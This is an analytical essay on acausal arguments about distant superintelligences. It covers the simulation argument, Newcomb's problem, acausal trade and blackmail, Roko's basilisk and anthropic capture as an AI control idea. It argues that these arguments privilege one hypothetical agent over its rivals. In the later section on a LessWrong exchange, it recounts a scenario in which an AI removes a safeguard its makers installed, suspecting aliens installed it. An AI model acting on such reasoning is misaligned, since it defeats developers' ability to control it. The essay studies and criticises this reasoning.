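# Privileging the hypothesis in acausal arguments about distant superintelligences

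## What do acausal arguments claim?

An acausal argument is an argument that an agent should act on its expectations about other agents with which it has no cause-and-effect contact. The other agent is usually a superintelligence, which Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, describes as an AI "whose intelligence far exceeds our own across the board". It might be in a galaxy too far away for light ever to cross the gap, or in another universe, so that no signal can pass between it and us. Proponents hold that it can still give us reasons to act, because it may be simulating us, trading with us or threatening us. Critics reply that proponents have picked one possible superintelligence out of an enormous number, and that the others would want different things. They call this mistake privileging the hypothesis, which means focusing on one possibility without the evidence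 needed to pick it out from the alternatives.

In this literature, a utility function represents what an agent wants by ranking outcomes numerically. The standard example is an AI that ranks possible futures only by the number of paperclips in them. Base reality is the physical world that is not a simulation. Measure is the weight a theorist gives to a world, or to a copy of an agent, when there may be infinitely many of them and counting them yields no ratio. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quotes an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who accepts that some of his copies across a multiverse are in simulations but thinks this is so only to "quite a small degree, compared to raw physics".

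### Counting simulated observers

Most acausal arguments rely on the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. He supposed that a technologically mature civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate the whole mental history of its ancestors many times over, and that the simulated people would be conscious. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach humanity's present stage, and that 100 billion people live in each before it matures or dies out. If ten of these civilisations each simulate 1,000 full histories, there are 10,000 simulated histories and 1,000 unsimulated ones, so about 91% of people with lives like ours are simulated. In general, if a fraction f of civilisations run simulations and each runs N histories, the simulated share is fN/(fN + 1).

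The share is small only if fN is small. Bostrom therefore concluded that at least one of these must be true: almost no civilisation reaches maturity, almost no mature civilisation cares to run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. Applying the last option to oneself requires a further principle: someone who cannot tell which observer she is should spread her confidence evenly over the candidates. Bostrom does not claim to know which option holds. According to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated on the order of 20%.

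The result depends on how many people each civilisation holds. If the 990 civilisations in the example that never run simulations each held a thousand times as many people as the others, the simulated share would drop to about 1%. In *A patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported a bug in the original reasoning and offered two repairs that both keep the conclusion. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch argues that we have to trust the physics we observe to estimate how many simulations a civilisation could run, while doubting the equally ordinary evidence that we have flesh-and-blood bodies. Birch sees no good ground for trusting one and doubting the other, and so no good reason to accept the conclusion.

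Even if the count is sound, it doesn't show who runs the simulations or what they want from the people inside. Bostrom made this point himself in a reply published in Schwitzgebel (2011), *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*. He thought the practical import of the hypothesis was "perhaps initially relatively slight" and expected it to grow only as people came to understand the simulators' motives. He advised diffidence about those motives, which someone who offers an acausal argument has to supply.

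### Acting on a correlation

Someone who believes in a distant superintelligence might still ask why she should do anything about it, since she can't causally affect it. The usual answer draws on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the puzzle, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts her choice and fills the boxes. It puts $1,000 in the transparent box whatever it predicts, and it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that she will take that box alone.

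Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one, and the player's choice cannot change the contents. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, players who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what her act would cause, so she takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, she considers what her act would indicate about the world, so she takes only the opaque box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong, and the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed timeless and updateless decision theory. Under these theories, roughly, she should choose as if she were deciding the result of her reasoning wherever anyone carries it out or models it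 accurately, including inside the predictor.

The same disagreement arises in the prisoner's dilemma, which is closer to trade. In the version in LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, two players who both cooperate get $10 each, two who both defect get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $15 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of the first, following the same reasoning in another room, the two will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each. A causal decision theorist still defects, because she treats the copy's move as fixed and independent of her own. Someone who takes the correlation into account cooperates, although her cooperation does not cause the copy's.

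The match need not be perfect. If the other player makes the same move as she does with probability q, her expected payoff is 10q dollars from cooperating and 15 − 14q from defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 62.5%. Below that figure she should defect, even on a theory that counts correlations. This matters for any deal between a human and a superintelligence because their reasoning may have very little in common, and the argument about copies does not show that their choices are correlated enough to justify cooperating.

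### Trade and blackmail without contact

Acausal trade extends this cooperation to agents that are not copies. Two agents who never communicate each do what the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. According to LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, the agents need not share a utility function, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. They may be too far apart for light to travel between them, or in separate branches of a quantum multiverse, or one may live in the other's future.

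A toy case on the same page has one agent that values time and another that values space. Each may find itself in a universe rich in the resource that only the other one wants. Put numbers to it: in such a universe, an agent can produce 1 unit of value for itself or 10 units for its counterpart. If both serve themselves they get 1 each, and if both serve the other they get 10 each. An agent that is unsure whether its counterpart exists and would reciprocate, and gives this a probability p, expects 10p from trading against 1 from going alone. It should trade if p exceeds 10%. (This leaves out what a counterpart might give regardless.)

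So the deal depends on an estimate of which other agents exist. LessWrong concedes that when goals are complex and arbitrary, an agent may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing. The proposed remedy is to divide its favours among possible partners in proportion to their probability. Trade also requires each side to predict the other well and the weaker side to have something worth giving. Two superintelligences might manage this, but a human who has to guess what a superintelligence in another universe would do is in a much worse position.

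Acausal blackmail is a supposed threat by a distant agent, which the victim learns of only by reasoning that such an agent could exist. In LessWrong's illustration, Alice lives before Bob, an artificial agent, and knows his source code exactly. The code makes Bob do things Alice dislikes unless she has left him a large sum of money. If Alice is certain that Bob will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. The threat would fail if Bob followed causal decision theory, because Alice's choice would already be made by the time he ran, so punishing her would gain him nothing, and she could see from his code that he wouldn't do it. The threat works only if Bob treats his own conduct as correlated with her prediction of it. Alice may also be the kind of agent that never gives in to threats, in which case Bob gains nothing by making one.

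### From Nelson's deterrent to anthropic capture

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga described a villain, Dr Evil, who learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr Evil ought to surrender because he cannot tell whether he is the duplicate. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a similar way to deter a dangerous AI on the SL4 mailing list. He imagined a rogue AI, let loose in 2040, that wants only to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places and is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware. Nelson would publicly promise in advance that if humanity got a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue with the same beliefs and observations. He would switch the copy off if it tried to destroy mankind and let it finish C if it relented.

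The rogue AI reads the promise and cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Suppose it expects to finish C with probability 99% if it consumes the Earth and 95% if it spares humanity. If it gives probability s to being the copy, its chance of success from consuming the Earth falls to 0.99 × (1 − s), and sparing humanity becomes the better choice once s exceeds about 4%. This requires no exotic decision theory, because if the AI is the copy, its act causes its own reward or punishment. The calculation does require a goal that a simulated AI can fulfil as well as a real one, and a simulator who knows what to offer. Critics later objected that nobody could promise to simulate every rogue AI with every possible calculation in mind. Defenders answered that a random sample would be enough if each possible rogue AI then thought it likely enough that it was in the sample. *Things that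 could go wrong* (2007), a blog post about the scheme, called it a possible last line of defence but not a foolproof one. The same blog noted that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion about Dr Evil, and included a guess that he would not give in if he were in Dr Evil's place.

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied the threat to humans. He suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat would increase donations now, making the AI's creation more likely. People who had thought about the argument would be especially at risk because they could model the AI better. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko's AI is a borderline case of a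 distant agent because it lies in our own future, so we could affect it even though it could not affect us.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recounts that other LessWrong users promptly rejected the reasoning, and that Roko himself had offered it as a reason never to build such an AI, not as a reason to fund one. Outsiders nonetheless took the ban as a sign that the site's users believed the argument, and the website RationalWiki and a 2014 article in *Slate* spread that impression. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article in religious studies, treats the episode as a case of implicit religion and traces how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments.

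In a later explanation reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that once the AI exists, it has no motive to punish anyone for the past, because doing so would use resources and gain nothing. He says a blackmailer would always prefer that its victims believe the threat without its having to carry it out, and that nobody on Earth knows enough about the AI to rule out such a bluff. These replies take Roko's particular AI as given and address whether it would follow through. They don't address why one should think about that AI rather than some other.

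The usual name for restraining an AI in this way, anthropic capture, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* defines it as a control method in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Matolcsi traces the idea from Nelson through Bostrom to his own proposal, under which a successful future civilisation would reward simulated AIs for sparing humans. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues against the cruder plan of fooling an AI with an environment that humans can build today, on the grounds that a smart AI would notice when it had left. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) presents a "Simulation Theology" for AI systems and proposes testing whether this worldview would make them deceive less.

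### The four premises

Arguments addressed to people, as opposed to AIs, tend to run as follows. Somewhere there is a superintelligence that wants paperclips to exist everywhere, including in places it can never reach. It simulates your life a million times and gives a thousand happy years to each copy of you that makes paperclips. You cannot tell whether you are one of the copies, so you should make paperclips. Four premises support that conclusion:

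1. A particular distant agent exists, with a particular utility function.
2. It runs many copies of you, enough that you should take seriously the thought of being one.
3. It rewards a particular act.
4. No other agent offsets the reward by rewarding a different or opposite act.

Arguments from pure trade replace the copies with accurate prediction, and arguments from blackmail replace the reward with a punishment for refusing. Both keep the same structure, which can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the agent exists, s the share of your copies (by measure) that it runs if it does, and r the probability that it rewards this act. Let V be the value of the reward, c the value of what you give up by acting, and L the net loss you should expect from other agents' demands if you comply. The act is worth doing only if p × s × r × V − L is greater than c. If p, s and r are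 each one in a thousand, the reward has to be worth more than a billion times what you give up, even if L is zero.

Bostrom's count, if it is right, supports the second premise only by showing that somebody may be running copies of people like us. Newcomb's problem and the dilemma between copies bear on whether a correlation can be a reason to act. The first and third premises require a reason to choose the agent that likes paperclips over one that detests them, and none of these arguments gives one. The fourth premise usually goes unstated, perhaps because it concerns every possible agent except the one in the story.

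## What is privileging the hypothesis?

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), which opens with a murder in a town of a million people. There are no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective concedes that nothing singles out any resident, but suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because it could have been him. Yudkowsky argues that if the detective chose the name at random, this already wrongs Snodgrass, even without accusing him of anything. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Privileging The Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky and Nesov stress that the detective must already have evidence for singling him out.

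The evidence for singling out a suspect can be of a kind that no court would accept, such as hearsay from an informant. But detectives need it before they investigate him, because people who investigate a suspect tend to look for confirmation. Yudkowsky imagines three detectives who each name a personal enemy: Mortimer, who has brown hair, Frederick, who has black hair, and Helen, who is blonde. A witness then reports that the person leaving the scene had brown hair, and the police conclude that Mortimer did it. If 400,000 of Largeville's million people have brown hair, the report only raises the chance of his guilt from one in a million to one in 400,000. The police mistake it for proof because they considered only three suspects, and Mortimer is the only one of them with brown hair.

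### Twenty bits for one name

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The odds that Snodgrass is guilty after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Each bit of evidence against him doubles the odds. They start at 1 to 999,999, so it takes twenty bits, which multiply them by 1,048,576, to make them slightly better than even.

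Evidence of a million to one can still leave a suspect's guilt as uncertain as a coin toss. Suppose a test always picks out the murderer and wrongly picks out one innocent person in a million. If the police run it on a whole town of a million people, they should expect two names, and only one of them is the murderer's. Yudkowsky does the same calculation for a lottery with 131,115,985 combinations in an earlier essay, *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* He imagines a box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep supplies two bits of evidence. A player needs fourteen independent boxes to beep before the odds that a ticket is the winner reach two to one.

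Most of the twenty bits are needed to narrow a million people down to a short list. Cutting the town down to ten suspects takes about 16.6 bits, and picking one of the ten takes only 3.3 more. In Yudkowsky's own example, a diamond lies in one of a billion boxes, and it takes 27 bits to narrow them down to ten and another 4 to have better than even odds of choosing correctly. A detective who starts by asking whether Snodgrass did it has skipped the step that requires about five-sixths of the evidence. The police may then investigate him scrupulously and still go wrong, because they will treat a fact that fits thousands of other residents as evidence against him in particular.

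Yudkowsky applies this to scientific theories in *Einstein's Arrogance*. If there are 100 million candidate theories, about a hundred false ones will pass a test with a one-in-a-million false positive rate. He infers that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence for general relativity before anyone tested it, because otherwise he could not have found the right equations. Commenters objected that Einstein might have been lucky, and that anyone can arrive at a theory by tossing coins. A guess can be true, but someone who tosses a coin thirty times to choose among a billion theories has no more reason to believe the chosen theory than any other. Similarly, the person who first described a superintelligence that rewards paperclip-making might have guessed right, but that possibility is not a reason to make paperclips.

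Twenty bits of evidence is not a lot in ordinary life. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Xu points out that when he tells someone his name is Mark Xu, the listener's odds that this is his name go from perhaps one in a million to about twenty to one, which takes roughly 24 bits. One short sentence can provide that much evidence because there is a reliable causal connection between a person's name and what he says it is. Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know about. A distant superintelligence is causally independent of us, so it cannot tell us about itself or leave any traces. We can still learn about the laws of physics, the size of the universe and how a civilisation like ours comes to build AIs. This may make some kinds of agent more likely than others, but it's much harder to see how it could single out one agent.

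### What a detail costs

The Largeville calculation gave every resident the same starting probability, which doesn't work for possible minds. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that nobody can spread probability evenly over an infinite list of hypotheses, because each one's share would be zero. Even on a finite list, the answer depends on what one counts. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and knows only that the urn contains black and white balls. If every possible number of black draws is equally likely, the chance that all 1,000 are black is 1 in 1,001. If every possible sequence of colours is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. In the same way, someone could arrive at a probability of one half just by dividing the possibilities into "a superintelligence rewards paperclip-making"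 and "none does".

The usual alternative is a simplicity prior, a starting probability that falls as the shortest full description of a hypothesis grows. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a plain coffee mug with the same mug with a word printed on it, which takes longer to describe. They also compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A few words can specify the nines, but the random digits have to be written out in full. Theorists make this precise by counting the bits in the shortest computer program that produces a description, a number called its Kolmogorov complexity.

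In a prior of the kind Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^-K, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Hutter's introductory guide, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes the prior as a compromise between Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data. The hypothesis that a superintelligence that wants paperclips exists therefore keeps some probability, however long its description.

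Ordinary language is a bad guide to these lengths. In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky contrasts Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, with the Norse explanation that lightning comes from an angry god. The god seems simpler because we already know what anger is, but a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far shorter than one that simulates a mind capable of anger. "An AI that wants paperclips" is also a short phrase for something complicated, because a program would have to specify both the intelligence and what counts as a paperclip. This added length doesn't help explain our observations, which would be the same whether or not that AI existed in another universe.

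Nobody can calculate the exact weights, because that requires a sum over infinitely many programs (*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, 2025). The weights also depend on the programming language. For any string, there is some contrived language in which its description is one bit long. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that between languages not contrived to favour particular strings, lengths should differ by no more than the length of a short translating program. That helps when comparing a mug with a galaxy, but a translator of only 50 bits could still change a probability by a factor of 2^50. So critics who quote an exact figure for a distant agent claim more than the method supports.

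The claim that added details lower a story's probability doesn't depend on any of this. Under every prior, A and B together are at most as probable as A alone. Suppose that some superintelligence exists, that one in 1,024 of those that might exist would have the goal in the story, that one in 64 of those with the goal would take an interest in human beings, and that one in 16 of those would reward the act in question. These fractions correspond to 10, 6 and 4 bits, or 20 bits in total, so the agent in the story is about as unlikely as Snodgrass's guilt. Each fraction has to take account of the details before it. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere might naturally reward people for making them, in which case adding the reward rule lowers the probability very little once the goal is assumed.

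Adding details to a claim can't make it more probable, but people tend to find detailed claims more believable. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recounts a 1982 experiment in which professional forecasters judged either the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, or the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the suspension would follow. Those who saw the longer scenario gave it higher probabilities, even though it can't happen without the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and people find a story easier to believe when it includes a reason. An acausal argument seems more plausible in the same way when its author explains why the superintelligence wants paperclips and how it decides whom to reward.

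### Some superintelligence, or this one

A LessWrong wiki entry also called *burdensome details* makes the complementary point that unspecified details "can be summed over". The claim that some superintelligence exists somewhere doesn't specify what it wants, so the claim's probability is the total for all the possible agents. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* calculates that a billion yes-or-no design choices would allow 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds. A claim that at least one of them has some property then has that many chances to be true, while a claim that all of them have it has as many chances to be false. Yudkowsky concluded in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that almost any logically consistent property belongs to at least one possible mind, which makes it easy to describe a possible superintelligence that would reward any given act.

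Suppose you are 95% sure that at least one superintelligence exists somewhere. Someone describes one with 30 particular traits, such as whether it runs simulations, whether it includes humans in them and whether it keeps its promises. If each trait has two equally likely settings and is independent of the others, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, equally likely combinations. If only one superintelligence exists, the chance that it matches the description is less than one in a billion.

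If the universe is large enough, this agent probably does exist. Among ten billion superintelligences with independently chosen traits, about nine should match, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. But the argument also requires that a matching agent be the one that matters to you, for instance because it runs copies of you. If exactly one of the ten billion does that, and you have no idea which, the chance that it has all 30 traits is still about one in a billion, and a larger universe would not raise that chance.

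The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the traits are independent and evenly split. If ten of them determined the other twenty, the chance would be about one in a thousand. If 90% of superintelligences had each of the traits in the story, the chance would be about 4%, even if all 30 were independent. A defender of an acausal argument can therefore answer the objection by giving reasons to believe that the traits are common or tend to go together, which is what the critics are asking for.

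### When the charge is fair

Privileging a hypothesis is different from assigning it a low probability. An officer can reasonably give Snodgrass a one-in-a-million chance of being the murderer, but it is a mistake to accept that figure and still have Snodgrass's house searched first. A low starting probability also doesn't refute a hypothesis. The listener who learned Xu's name would have thought that name very unlikely beforehand, yet it was the right one.

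Considering a hypothesis for a good reason is also fine, and commenters on Yudkowsky's essay gave several examples. If a tradition thousands of years old holds that Troy stood on a certain spot, it makes sense to dig there first, because the tradition may go back to people who knew. One commenter argued that the Bible and the Koran, with their millions of adherents, are reason enough to consider the gods they describe, though they fall well short of proof. This seems right, and it counts against Yudkowsky's comparison of belief in Jehovah with belief in any of a trillion other gods. But writers on AI picked paperclips as an illustration, and no tradition or witness supports that choice.

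The charge of privileging the hypothesis is easy to misuse. In the essay, Yudkowsky directed it mainly at the view that quantum mechanics describes a single world. He favoured the view that all possible outcomes of a measurement occur, each in its own world. One commenter replied that a view almost everyone had held until recently deserved to remain a contender. Another listed four further interpretations and accused Yudkowsky of presenting a false choice between two. The charge can't settle such a dispute until someone has checked what evidence the hypothesis's supporters have.

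For acausal arguments, this means looking at each step. Bostrom's count bears on whether somebody is simulating us, not on who it is. Using it to infer who resembles a mistake Yudkowsky describes, in which creationists point to a dispute among evolutionary theorists and conclude that intelligent design may be right. The dispute is about which naturalistic account of evolution is correct, so it doesn't support a designer. Likewise, uncertainty about who might be simulating us gives no special support to any particular candidate.

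### A bias or an error?

One commenter doubted that privileging a hypothesis is a fallacy, arguing that it does harm only because of "the biases that humans happen to have". Another developed the point by imagining a perfectly rational being who picks a resident of Largeville at random, correctly works out the chance that that resident is the murderer, and moves on to the next. Such a being could start with Snodgrass without harm. Others linked the mistake to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a given starting point, and to availability, the tendency to overrate what comes easily to mind. One reply pointed out that machines can fail similarly, since a speech recogniser with a fixed list of phrases will match an unexpected sound to the nearest phrase on its list.

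The objection is right that thinking about an arbitrary hypothesis breaks no rule of logic, and philosophers often do it to good effect. But it is harmless for the rational being in the example only because that being gives Snodgrass the correct probability and then considers everyone else. Someone who makes paperclips because of the story has either given the agent more probability than her evidence supports or stopped before considering what other agents might want. In the inequality from the previous section, she has set p or r too high, or has left L at zero without checking. These would be calculation errors for any reasoner, and human biases explain why people make them so easily.

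However, correcting p and r may not defeat the argument, because a large enough reward can still outweigh a tiny probability unless other agents' demands cancel the gain.

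## How do many independent superintelligences weaken the argument?

The inequality in the first section combined the demands of all the other agents into one number, L, which people who offer acausal arguments tend to leave at zero. An exchange on LessWrong in September 2024 shows why that is hard to justify. It took place in the comments on Lorec's post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, which claims that distant superintelligences will by default exploit any AI that people haven't designed carefully enough, so that it no longer shares our aims.

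Yudkowsky suggested a safeguard for the first superintelligences, which would do one narrow task, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells. This "epistemic exclusion" would stop such an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Lorec expects the AI to remove it. In Lorec's story, the AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed messages suggest he may not be on Earth. The AI then notices it has trouble thinking about distant minds. Its makers probably installed the block to protect it, but the AI suspects that alien superintelligences posing as its makers may have installed it, and removes it. Lorec admits that this is only one scenario and that generalising from it invites obvious objections.

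The story assumes that distant superintelligences could gain power over an AI that thought about them. This idea had appeared earlier in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day speculation about God, which listed "simulation capture" among the five ideas readers would need to understand. A critic in the comments on Lorec's post asked how the superintelligences would gain this power.

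### TOM and EGBERT

The critic imagined that people on Earth build an AI called TOM. Somewhere else in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT, which has never had any contact with TOM or Earth, has made a trillion copies of TOM for unfathomable reasons. TOM somehow comes to suspect this. Since the copies outnumber the original by a trillion to one, TOM decides that it is almost certainly a copy and had better do what EGBERT wants.

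The critic asked how TOM could know that EGBERT exists, and how it could know what EGBERT wants. Even if TOM knew both, there might be an EGBERT-2 that has also made a trillion copies of TOM and wants something different from them. The critic asked why TOM should then obey EGBERT rather than EGBERT-2. More than 14 years after Roko's post, the critic knew of nobody who had proposed coherent answers. The first two questions challenge the first and third of the four premises listed earlier, and the question about EGBERT-2 challenges the fourth.

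According to the critic, TOM can't justify believing in EGBERT without also giving itself a reason to believe in EGBERT-2. It has no evidence of EGBERT in particular, so it has to rely on a general theory on which a great many worlds exist. One such theory is modal realism, the philosopher David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours. If every possible world exists, some contain EGBERT, but others contain EGBERT-2, EGBERT-3 and so on, and their contradictory agendas give TOM conflicting incentives. If TOM rejects theories of this kind, it avoids the rivals but also loses its reason to believe in EGBERT.

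The critic overstates one step by claiming that only modal realism and many-worlds theories could justify believing in EGBERT. A single universe might be large enough to contain agents of almost every kind, as in the earlier example of ten billion superintelligences. This doesn't help TOM, because a universe that large would contain EGBERT's rivals too.

A defender could give a better reply by accepting that the rivals exist and arguing that EGBERT outweighs them, perhaps because civilisations tend to build AIs with goals like EGBERT's. Modal realism implies that EGBERT and EGBERT-2 both exist, but it doesn't determine how much weight TOM should give to each. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, some branches have much more weight than others, and some conceivable agents may not exist in any branch. This reply would answer the critic, but it would require evidence about which AIs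 civilisations build, and Lorec's replies contain none.

### Why no hints can arrive

When the critic asked how anyone could work out what a distant superintelligence wants, Lorec answered that it would be the same as with a person who isn't speaking plainly, "by picking up on its hints". Lorec added that this typically goes disastrously, that many cultures warn against bargaining with demons, and that nobody should try it.

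The critic replied that there can't be any hints in this scenario. TOM on Earth is causally independent of EGBERT, so nothing EGBERT does can affect it. EGBERT's copies of TOM must have exactly the same experiences as the original, because otherwise a TOM could use the difference to tell whether it was a copy. Since the original receives no hints, the copies can't receive any either.

EGBERT could choose to send hints to its copies anyway. But a TOM that received one would know that it was in a simulation EGBERT controlled, so it wouldn't need acausal reasoning to see why it should cooperate. The original TOM would receive no hint, and EGBERT would lose its influence over the one TOM it could not reach by ordinary means.

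The critic wrote that a TOM that receives hints is "definitely in a simulation", but an original TOM could also see a hint by coincidence. Suppose that one original in a million finds, by chance, a pattern in radio noise that looks like an order to make paperclips. EGBERT puts the same pattern into every simulation it runs, and there are as many copies as originals. A TOM that sees the pattern should then give odds of a million to one that it is a copy, but it can't be certain. An original that saw it might obey EGBERT by mistake. However, 999,999 originals in every million would see nothing, so EGBERT would gain almost no influence over them, and the critic's conclusion needs only a small correction.

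EGBERT is also too isolated to observe Earth, so it has to work out from theory that an AI like TOM might exist, and then reproduce TOM's situation accurately enough that no copy notices a difference. The critic doesn't address this difficulty and has EGBERT copy an AI from "a hypothetical place called Earth". If EGBERT gets TOM's situation wrong, it has copied some other AI, and TOM has no reason to think it is one of those copies.

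The argument from isolation rules out messages, but TOM might still learn something about distant agents by reasoning about what kinds of minds are likely to exist. A commenter in another online discussion, about acausal extortion, compared this to playing against a chess program. You can't predict its exact moves, but you don't have to assume it would sacrifice a queen as readily as a pawn. The comparison is only partly apt, because people know how chess is scored and can study thousands of a program's games, whereas TOM doesn't know what EGBERT is trying to achieve and has never seen it do anything.

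### What Newcomb's problem takes as given

Lorec had first responded by asking whether the critic would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Lorec presumably thought that someone who takes one box already accepts that a choice can matter without causing anything, and so has no principled reason to ignore EGBERT. The critic replied that Newcomb's problem requires far fewer leaps of faith. The player only has to believe that the predictor is accurate, which might be reasonable if, for example, the player is a computer program and the predictor has a copy of it.

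Lorec asked how the player would know this, and how it would know that it wasn't the copy. The critic called this "kind of a technical detail", but dismissed the question too quickly, having just asked how TOM could know about EGBERT. A better answer is that the player and the predictor live in the same world, so the player can check the predictor's record or watch someone copy its code. TOM can't do anything similar with EGBERT.

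Lorec's question about being the copy is good, but it doesn't help EGBERT much. If the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the player, a player who might be that copy has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, because doing so may cause the predictor to put the million dollars in it. The critic expressed interest in this idea, and Nelson's deterrent relied on similar uncertainty. In both cases, though, the player or the rogue AI has learned from someone in its own world what will earn the reward.

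Newcomb's problem also states the rule by which the predictor fills the boxes, and the best choice can depend on that rule. Suppose the predictor is still right 99% of the time, but the player thinks it equally likely to follow the usual rule or the reverse one, under which it puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts that she will take both boxes. If she takes only the opaque box, she can expect $990,000 under the usual rule and $10,000 under the reverse rule, for an average of $500,000. If she takes both, she can expect $11,000 under the usual rule and $991,000 under the reverse rule, for an average of $501,000. So even an evidential decision theorist, who would take only the opaque box in the original problem, should take both here.

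So a player can accept everything that one-boxers say about correlation and still have no reason to obey EGBERT, because she doesn't know what EGBERT rewards. But the critic's objection can fail when the prize is large, because even a very slight reason to expect one rule over the other can decide what she should do. With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, the break-even point is only about 50.05%, so she should take one box if she is 51% confident of the usual rule.

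### Adding up the demands

TOM's decision can be written as a sum over every agent that might be running copies of it. Let wᵢ be the weight that TOM gives to being one of agent i's copies. Let dᵢ be how much better agent i treats a copy that makes paperclips than one that doesn't, and let c be the cost of making them. TOM should make paperclips only if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > c

The value of d is positive for an agent that rewards making paperclips, negative for one that rewards refusing or punishes making them, and zero for one that treats TOM the same either way. The earlier inequality is a special case in which EGBERT's term is p × s × r × V and the other agents' terms add up to −L. Anyone who argues from EGBERT alone is treating one term as the total.

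To see the effect of the other terms, suppose that there is one original TOM, that all the simulators exist, and that each runs nine copies of TOM. TOM gives equal weight to being the original or any of the copies. An agent that gets what it wants from a copy rewards it with 100 units of value, and making paperclips loses 5 units. The last column of the table compares making paperclips with doing nothing.

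| Who runs copies of TOM | Chance that TOM is a copy | Chance that TOM is EGBERT's copy | Net gain from making paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGBERT, which rewards paperclips | 90% | 90% | +85 |
| EGBERT, and EGBERT-2, which rewards refusing | 94.7% | 47.4% | −5 |
| EGBERT, and 99 agents that each reward a different act | 99.9% | 1.0% | −4 |

With EGBERT alone, TOM expects a reward of 0.9 × 100, or 90 units, for making paperclips, and loses 5 units by making them. If EGBERT-2 also simulates TOM but rewards refusal, each simulator runs nine of the nineteen TOMs. TOM's expected reward from EGBERT for making paperclips then equals its expected reward from EGBERT-2 for refusing, so making them leaves TOM 5 units worse off. The result would be the same with a hundred agents split evenly between rewarding paperclips and rewarding refusal. This example does not show whether the demands of all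 possible agents balance in this way.

In the last row, none of the other 99 agents objects to paperclips, but each wants something else, and TOM has time for only one project. EGBERT runs just 9 of the 901 TOMs, so TOM can expect only about 1 unit from making paperclips, less than the 5 it gives up. This result is less secure than the one with EGBERT-2. If every agent offered 1,000 units, TOM could expect about 10 from making paperclips and would come out roughly 5 ahead. With EGBERT-2 as the only rival, raising both rewards to 1,000 would not change the result.

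Even at 1,000 units, TOM would have no special reason to obey EGBERT. If TOM would also lose 5 units by performing any of the other 99 acts, it would do equally well to choose any of them. It would have a reason to please one of the agents, but could pick which one at random. The critic's hypothesis was that acausal interaction between universes is "never rational", because rivals with contradictory agendas will always undermine it. That goes too far if the rivals merely want different things. When the rewards are high enough and nobody penalises TOM for serving someone else, obeying one of the agents is better than ignoring them all. The critic's argument requires agents that would reward TOM for refusing, or punish it for obeying, and that have enough weight to matter.

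The result also depends on what TOM would otherwise do. If it has already decided to do one of the other 99 acts, using the same resources, switching to paperclips gains nothing, however large the rewards are. An acausal argument that compares obeying EGBERT with doing nothing can make obedience look attractive even though dozens of other acts would be equally good.

### A copy of whom, and for what?

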